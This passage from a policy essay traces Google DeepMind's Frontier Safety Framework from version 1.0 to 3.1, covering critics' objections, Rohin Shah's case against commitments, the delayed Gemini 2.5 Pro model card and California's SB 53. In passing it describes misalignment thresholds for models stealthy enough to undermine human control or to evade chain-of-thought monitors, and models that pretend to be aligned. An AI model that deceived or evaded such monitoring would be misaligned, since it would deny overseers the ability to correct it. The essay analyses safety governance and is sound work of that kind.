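He objected more strongly to OpenAI itself. He argued that a framework is worth nothing if the company doesn't follow it, and not much if the company follows its letter but not its spirit. In his earlier review, he had similarly warned that a company could treat safety requirements as boxes to tick. Now he thought OpenAI had shown how it treated its promises. He said it had broken a public pledge of computing power for "superalignment", its project on controlling AI far more capable than people, and had driven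 out its leading safety staff. He also accused it of retaliating against an employee who took concerns about cybersecurity to the board. He listed these charges without arguing for them, as things his readers already knew.

He thought the missing GPT-4o scorecard mattered less, because the model was arguably no stronger than GPT-4 except at handling images and sound. It is also unclear whether OpenAI broke a rule. OpenAI describes the scorecard as a section of its public framework where it "will indicate" current risk levels, which suggests publication, but OpenAI never promises to release one with each model.

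Mowshowitz's argument also applies to vague policies. If a policy's value depends on whether the company follows it, outsiders need to be able to tell whether it does. OpenAI's policy was specific enough that critics could ask where the promised scorecard was. DeepMind's had no comparable commitments, so critics had much less to check.

Stein-Perlman was also concerned about Microsoft. He wrote that OpenAI shared all its models with Microsoft, its main partner, but that OpenAI's framework did not bind Microsoft. He had little faith in Microsoft's own procedures. Microsoft had said that its safety committee approved tests in India of the chatbot that became known as Sydney, and later had to retract this. Microsoft also claimed that it had a joint safety board with OpenAI that reviewed models before release. Stein-Perlman thought this sounded good, but Microsoft had not explained which capabilities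 would trigger a review or described any past reviews.

By contrast, Mowshowitz wrote, Anthropic had no corporate parent, and DeepMind's framework covered all of Google. Anthropic does have partners that distribute its models, but its policy requires contracts that hold them to the same or similar safety measures. Neither version 1.0 of DeepMind's framework nor the announcement by Dragan and colleagues supports his claim about Google with an explicit rule for the whole company. He may still have been right in practice about models that DeepMind builds. DeepMind writes that its deployment safeguards may apply to "models and their descendants", which could cover versions that other Google teams adapt, though this is an inference about particular models.

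Mowshowitz also wrongly listed "unknown unknowns" as missing from all three frameworks. OpenAI's framework has a section with that title, in which the company promises to keep looking for new categories of risk, and he had praised the idea in his earlier review.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both since rewritten their policies. The main chapters of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, in effect since 8 July, cover a safety roadmap, risk reports and governance. The AI Safety Levels (ASLs) that readers compared in 2024 are now in an appendix. OpenAI has kept more of its policy's structure. As quoted by METR, version 2 of its Preparedness Framework still requires safeguards for "high" models before deployment and for "critical" models during development. That framework remains in use alongside OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which was written with the EU's AI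 Act in mind.

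## DeepMind's defence and what it did afterwards

DeepMind's staff did not dispute the main criticism of version 1.0. When Stein-Perlman wrote that a framework without commitments deserved little credit, a DeepMind employee replied in May 2024 that the company preferred to try it out for a while and fix any problems. The employee said that the science was young and best practice would keep changing, and that DeepMind was testing for dangerous capabilities anyway and had published results for Gemini 1.5. The employee was also glad that Google's leadership took commitments seriously and thought carefully about which ones to make.

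Three of DeepMind's safety researchers, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024), repeated this defence in August in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*. They agreed that commentators had "accurately" noted the lack of commitments and gave the same reason for it. Ultimately, they cared about "whether the work is actually done". They thought the Gemini 1.5 tests were enough to rule out extreme risk with high confidence, and also pointed to published results for Gemini 1.0 and Gemma 2. They wrote that the framework applies to Google, with its many separate uses of large models, which gives some support to Mowshowitz's claim that it covered the whole company.

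The Gemini tests are good evidence that DeepMind does its testing. The critics were worried about what DeepMind would do after an alarming result, and the tests are weak evidence about that because, by the researchers' own account, Gemini 1.5 had not produced one.

A commenter under the August post found the lack of commitments alarming and was frustrated that the researchers had dismissed the concern. The commenter quoted DeepMind's promise to "formulate a response plan" when a model passes its early warning tests, and argued that a promise to take some unspecified action was not a safety strategy or a basis for developing better practices. If it was too early for commitments, the commenter wanted to know when that would change and what DeepMind needed to learn first. Without an answer, the commenter thought, the laboratories seemed to be asking for unconditional trust.

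DeepMind's main reason for withholding promises was that the science is young. The commenter also argued that this was a better reason not to build the systems, because nobody knows how to make them safe and the results could be catastrophic. The commenter said that a company that builds them anyway should be able to state exactly what would make it stop, and that no laboratory had yet managed this.

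Probably no one could have specified an exact stopping point in 2024. But DeepMind could have adopted a cruder rule, promising to stop training after a warning until a named group of people had approved a written plan. That requires no settled science, and Anthropic's 2023 policy already included a pause of roughly this kind.

### Shah's case against promises

Rohin Shah gave a fuller argument in an interview with Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded on 4 December 2025. 80,000 Hours is an organisation that gives careers advice. By then Shah was head of AGI safety and alignment at DeepMind. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work. Shah stressed that he was speaking for himself and not for Google.

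Shah used "commitment" to mean a public statement that a company will do something now and in the future and will not change its mind, which he compared to tying yourself to the mast. His first objection was that researchers do change their minds about which measures are best. Two or three years earlier, people had liked the idea of adding more alignment research to a model's training data so that the model could later help with such research. The prevailing view now was that this material should be filtered out. A company that had committed to adding it would have been stuck with an approach that had come to be seen as a mistake.

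Shah's second objection was that a company will get out of promises made in a blog post if it wants to. He gave the example of Anthropic's policy, which used the word "commit" freely in its first version. Later versions weakened much of that language, and he thought that was right. He thought DeepMind's first framework, which critics had called weak and unambitious, described more accurately what Google was going to do. He said Google was "very paranoid about commitments", which made its words easier for him to trust than those of Anthropic or OpenAI.

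Wiblin suggested some promises are broad enough to be safe, such as giving qualified outside evaluators access to the models. Shah agreed these were better but thought even they could backfire, because tests on CBRN weapons produce dangerous information and many evaluators have weaker security than Google. He would rather have outside experts look closely at what companies do and publish their findings, redacted where necessary. His favourite public scorecard was AI Lab Watch, which belongs to Stein-Perlman, the framework's harshest reviewer.

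Shah is right about promises that fix technical details, and DeepMind's revisions are the best evidence. Version 1.0 defined its first machine learning threshold partly by a threefold speed-up in algorithmic progress. The next version used a twofold speed-up in AI progress as a whole, which Mowshowitz thought was the better measure. DeepMind also dropped its separate autonomy domain. If it had promised in 2024 to keep the original threshold or domain, it would have had to use a worse definition or break that promise.

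The argument does not apply to publishing test results. It is hard to imagine research showing that outsiders should learn less about whether a company tested its model. Dangerous details can be redacted, and DeepMind had already published results for several models without revealing any. A promise to publish a redacted report on the day of release would have remained sound. So would promises to name who approves a response plan and to say whether outsiders took part in the tests.

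The second objection doesn't show that promises are useless either. Shah could point to Anthropic's retreat because Anthropic had stated its earlier promises plainly in writing. His own remedy of auditors and scorecards also needs something like a commitment, because outsiders can only judge what a company lets them see. The alternative is to trust the people inside the company, but Shah told Wiblin that his team only advises. If Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, disagrees with its recommendation, Pichai's decision stands.

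### Three revisions

DeepMind has revised the framework three times, according to *Frontier Safety*, its page on the policy. The revisions are Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* Version 2.0 (4 February 2025), Version 3.0 (22 September 2025) and Version 3.1 (17 April 2026).

| | 1.0 (May 2024) | 2.0 (February 2025) | 3.0 (September 2025) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards tied to CCLs | Future work | A recommended security level for each misuse CCL, and a safety case before general release | Safety case before any external deployment, but Google may judge lower security adequate | Same approach, with stronger security for all misuse CCLs |
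| Misalignment | Future work | Two thresholds, with monitoring for the first | Same thresholds, "illustrative only" | First threshold kept at a lower tier, with regular risk assessments |
| Internal deployment | Some monitoring at deployment level 2 | Monitoring in high-stakes uses, for misalignment only | Safety case before large-scale internal use, for machine learning CCLs | Review before high-risk internal use, starting at the lower tier |
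| Pausing | "Would put on hold", or add protocols | Plan "may involve" a hold | No explicit hold | No explicit hold |
| Testing | Aim of every 6x in effective compute and every 3 months | "Regularly" | For a new model's first external deployment, and after material gains | Before that deployment, with an exception for low-risk releases |

The largest improvement was in tying safeguards to CCLs. In version 2.0, Google recommended RAND's security level 2 for the CBRN threshold and both cyber thresholds, level 3 for a model that speeds up AI research, and level 4 for one that automates it. Any model that reached a CCL would also need a safety case, which a company governance body would have to approve before the model's general release.

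These levels were lower than a reader of version 1.0 might have expected, because DeepMind had described its own level 1 in that version, the first step above ordinary practice, as roughly RAND's level 3. The comparison is rough because DeepMind had been using RAND's interim report. For version 3.1, Google created a "Security Level 2+" for the misuse thresholds, with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals. Its examples include insider-risk teams and advanced red-teaming. The DeepMind employee had said in 2024 that Google already had these, so the new level may partly describe existing practice.

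Since version 3.0, the framework has also said that Google may accept a model with less than the recommended level of security if it judges the protection adequate, for example because it matches what other companies give to similar models. Google could easily meet that standard with poor security if the whole industry were careless.

DeepMind first strengthened its provisions on misalignment, then weakened them, then partly restored them. Version 2.0 introduced a threshold for models with enough stealth and awareness of their situation that DeepMind could not rule out that they would seriously undermine human control. As the safeguard, DeepMind proposed an automated monitor that reads the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering. A second threshold covered models that could evade such monitoring, and DeepMind admitted that it was still researching what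 to do about those.

In version 3.0, Google kept both thresholds but set no criteria for deciding whether the risk was acceptable. Version 3.1 removed the second threshold but restored some force to the first. When a model reaches it, Google will periodically assess the risk, including from high-risk internal uses, and will add safeguards if it finds that risk unacceptable. However, the first threshold is now a "Tracked Capability Level", a new tier for harm that is significant but not severe, which is an odd classification for a model that might seriously undermine human control.

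DeepMind has made its clearest progress on internal deployment. From version 3.0, a model that reaches a machine learning CCL needs an approved safety case before large-scale use inside Google. Version 3.1 replaced "large-scale" with "high-risk", meaning uses that could enable severe harm, such as building security systems or automating AI research. The new wording covers small but dangerous projects that the old wording could have missed. The rule still does not cover further development, and the misuse thresholds still require deployment safeguards only for external release. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, report that their team has helped build monitoring into AI agents that Google uses internally.

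DeepMind made the least progress on binding wording, and it weakened the wording on pausing. The optional hold in version 1.0 became only a possibility in version 2.0, and later versions dropped it. A reader can still infer a hold from those later versions, because a model that lacks adequate security does not meet the conditions for "further development". Version 3.0 introduced those conditions with "if, for example", and version 3.1 tightened them slightly by dropping "for example". None of the three revisions contains the word "commit". The threshold for AI research also no longer includes a speed-up figure and requires only that progress has accelerated "substantially".

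One change in version 3.1 goes against Shah's advice. He had told Wiblin that tests before release were mostly not worthwhile, since companies rush them to meet launch schedules, and a safety buffer lets a company rely on tests of an earlier model. Four months later, Google stated that it assesses each new frontier model before its first external deployment. That promise is much easier to check than a plan to test "regularly".

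*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent review on Substack, described the latest version as an improvement overall, but criticised the new governance section as thin and the framework for still relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability. The governance section supports the complaint, since version 2.0 named three internal councils that might approve response plans and version 3.1 names none.

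### How LessWrong received version 2.0

Mowshowitz reviewed version 2.0 in February 2025, alongside Meta's first framework, and called it good news overall. He welcomed the mapping from capabilities to safeguards, the brief section on governance and above all the attention to models that pretend to be aligned. He was content with "future work" as the answer for the hardest misalignment threshold, so long as DeepMind would halt if a model reached that threshold before the work was done.

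His complaints were mostly about lost precision. He had thought the sixfold testing interval too generous, but he wanted it back because he thought companies had not earned enough trust to go without hard commitments there. He wanted at least RAND's security level 3 for a model at any CCL, and he wanted persuasion and autonomy included as domains. DeepMind added harmful manipulation in version 3.0. He still thought Anthropic and OpenAI were further along.

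He misread one passage in DeepMind's favour. He praised the company for intending to inform governments when a model reached a dangerous threshold, even if safeguards had dealt with the risk. Google wrote only that it would "aim to" share information about an "unmitigated and material risk". He also asked what baseline DeepMind was using for its cyber threshold, a tenfold cut in an attacker's costs. A footnote gives the baseline as the AI tools of 2024, which is sensible because small advances then add up towards the threshold.

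Tyler Johnston, who tracks whether AI companies keep their promises, objected to a disclaimer near the start of version 2.0. DeepMind wrote that some safeguards do society much less good unless every leading developer adopts them, and that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on" whether others adopted similar ones. Companies were publishing these policies to meet the Seoul deadline, and Johnston asked sarcastically whether he had missed a clause in the Seoul commitments that let a company abandon its promises if others did worse. He wanted the companies to label the policies as statements of intent if that was all they were.

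Mowshowitz had praised the same passage because he agreed that everyone at the frontier needs to cooperate. Both reactions are reasonable. DeepMind can argue that one careful company cannot protect the world from careless ones, but the "may depend" wording also lets it drop any safeguard when a rival does. DeepMind removed that wording in version 3.0 and kept the argument for collective action, but its rules still let it consider rivals' safeguards when setting its own.

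Johnston also graded the companies' policies when the Seoul deadline arrived. He found both compliance and quality much worse than he had hoped, and thought the policies differed mainly in how vague they were.

Several revisions match what the critics had asked for, but no source shows that the criticism caused them. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* already listed the mapping of safeguards and misalignment as future work, before anyone had reviewed it. In August 2024, Shah and colleagues called the mapping a high priority. The closest link concerns internal deployment. The DeepMind employee told Stein-Perlman in 2024 that the machine learning thresholds would require thinking about it, and DeepMind later added rules for those thresholds. However, the employee may only have been describing plans the team already had.

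### Testing and publication

By its own account, DeepMind met its target of implementing the framework by early 2025. When it published version 2.0, Google DeepMind (2025) announced that it had implemented the framework in its processes for evaluating models such as Gemini 2.0. Outsiders could not check how fully it had done so. The implementation cannot have included a fixed match between thresholds and safeguards, because DeepMind first published one that same day.

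On 25 March 2025, Google made its next major release, Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental, free for anyone to use and published nothing about its safety tests. On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that the company had not published a model card, the usual document on how a model works and how its developer tested it, because the release was "experimental". Both dates come from *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) described the missing model card as an apparent violation of promises Google had made to the US government and at international summits.

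Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the model's release. Google promised separate reports on dangerous capabilities at regular intervals, with one "coming soon". In *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, Kahn and Nolan (2025) quoted an AI governance expert who called the six-page card "meager" and "worrisome". Google added a mention of outside testers on 28 April. According to PauseAI's *Open Letter Background Information*, Google did not name the testers or say whether governments were involved, either in that update or in the technical reports that followed by June.

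British lawmakers later wrote to the company about the delay. They called it "a troubling breach of trust with governments" (Fortune, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust*, 2025).

Some LessWrong readers defended Google. One pointed out that its promise to "publicly report" on its models had no deadline, and that Meta and xAI were far worse at publishing test results. PauseAI partly conceded the point about the deadline, accusing Google of breaking only the spirit of that commitment. But it said Google had broken another Seoul commitment outright by refusing to say whether governments had taken part in the tests. None of this violated DeepMind's own framework, which contained no promise to publish results. Still, the episode weakens Shah's claim that Google's caution makes its promises easier to trust, because outsiders had taken those promises to mean more than Google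 did.

The comparison with other companies is mostly accurate. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* rated the published biological and chemical tests for leading models. It found a moderate level of detail for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a high level for Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and no published tests for DeepSeek's R1.

Google's reporting has since become more systematic. In November 2025 it published the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), a separate document on how the framework applied to that model. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an entry in an archive of company documents, Google publicly disclosed that the later Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the CCL, and that safeguards remained active. Critics had worried in 2024 about this situation, in which a model sets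 off a warning.

Shah and Farquhar credit the framework with helping Google start work on safeguards well before it needed them. They give the example of probes, small classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs of misuse. Probes are complicated to add because they touch many parts of the systems that run Google's models. If Shah and Farquhar are right, the framework has been useful to Google even where it promised the public little.

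California has since made some of these voluntary practices mandatory. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Developers must also publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments, including any role for outside evaluators, by the day they deploy a new frontier model. A three-week wait like the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably break that rule now, unless Google could show that an experimental release is not a deployment. Developers can still rewrite their frameworks if they publish the changes and their reasons within 30 days. Where a framework only lists things a response plan "may include", the attorney general has little to enforce.
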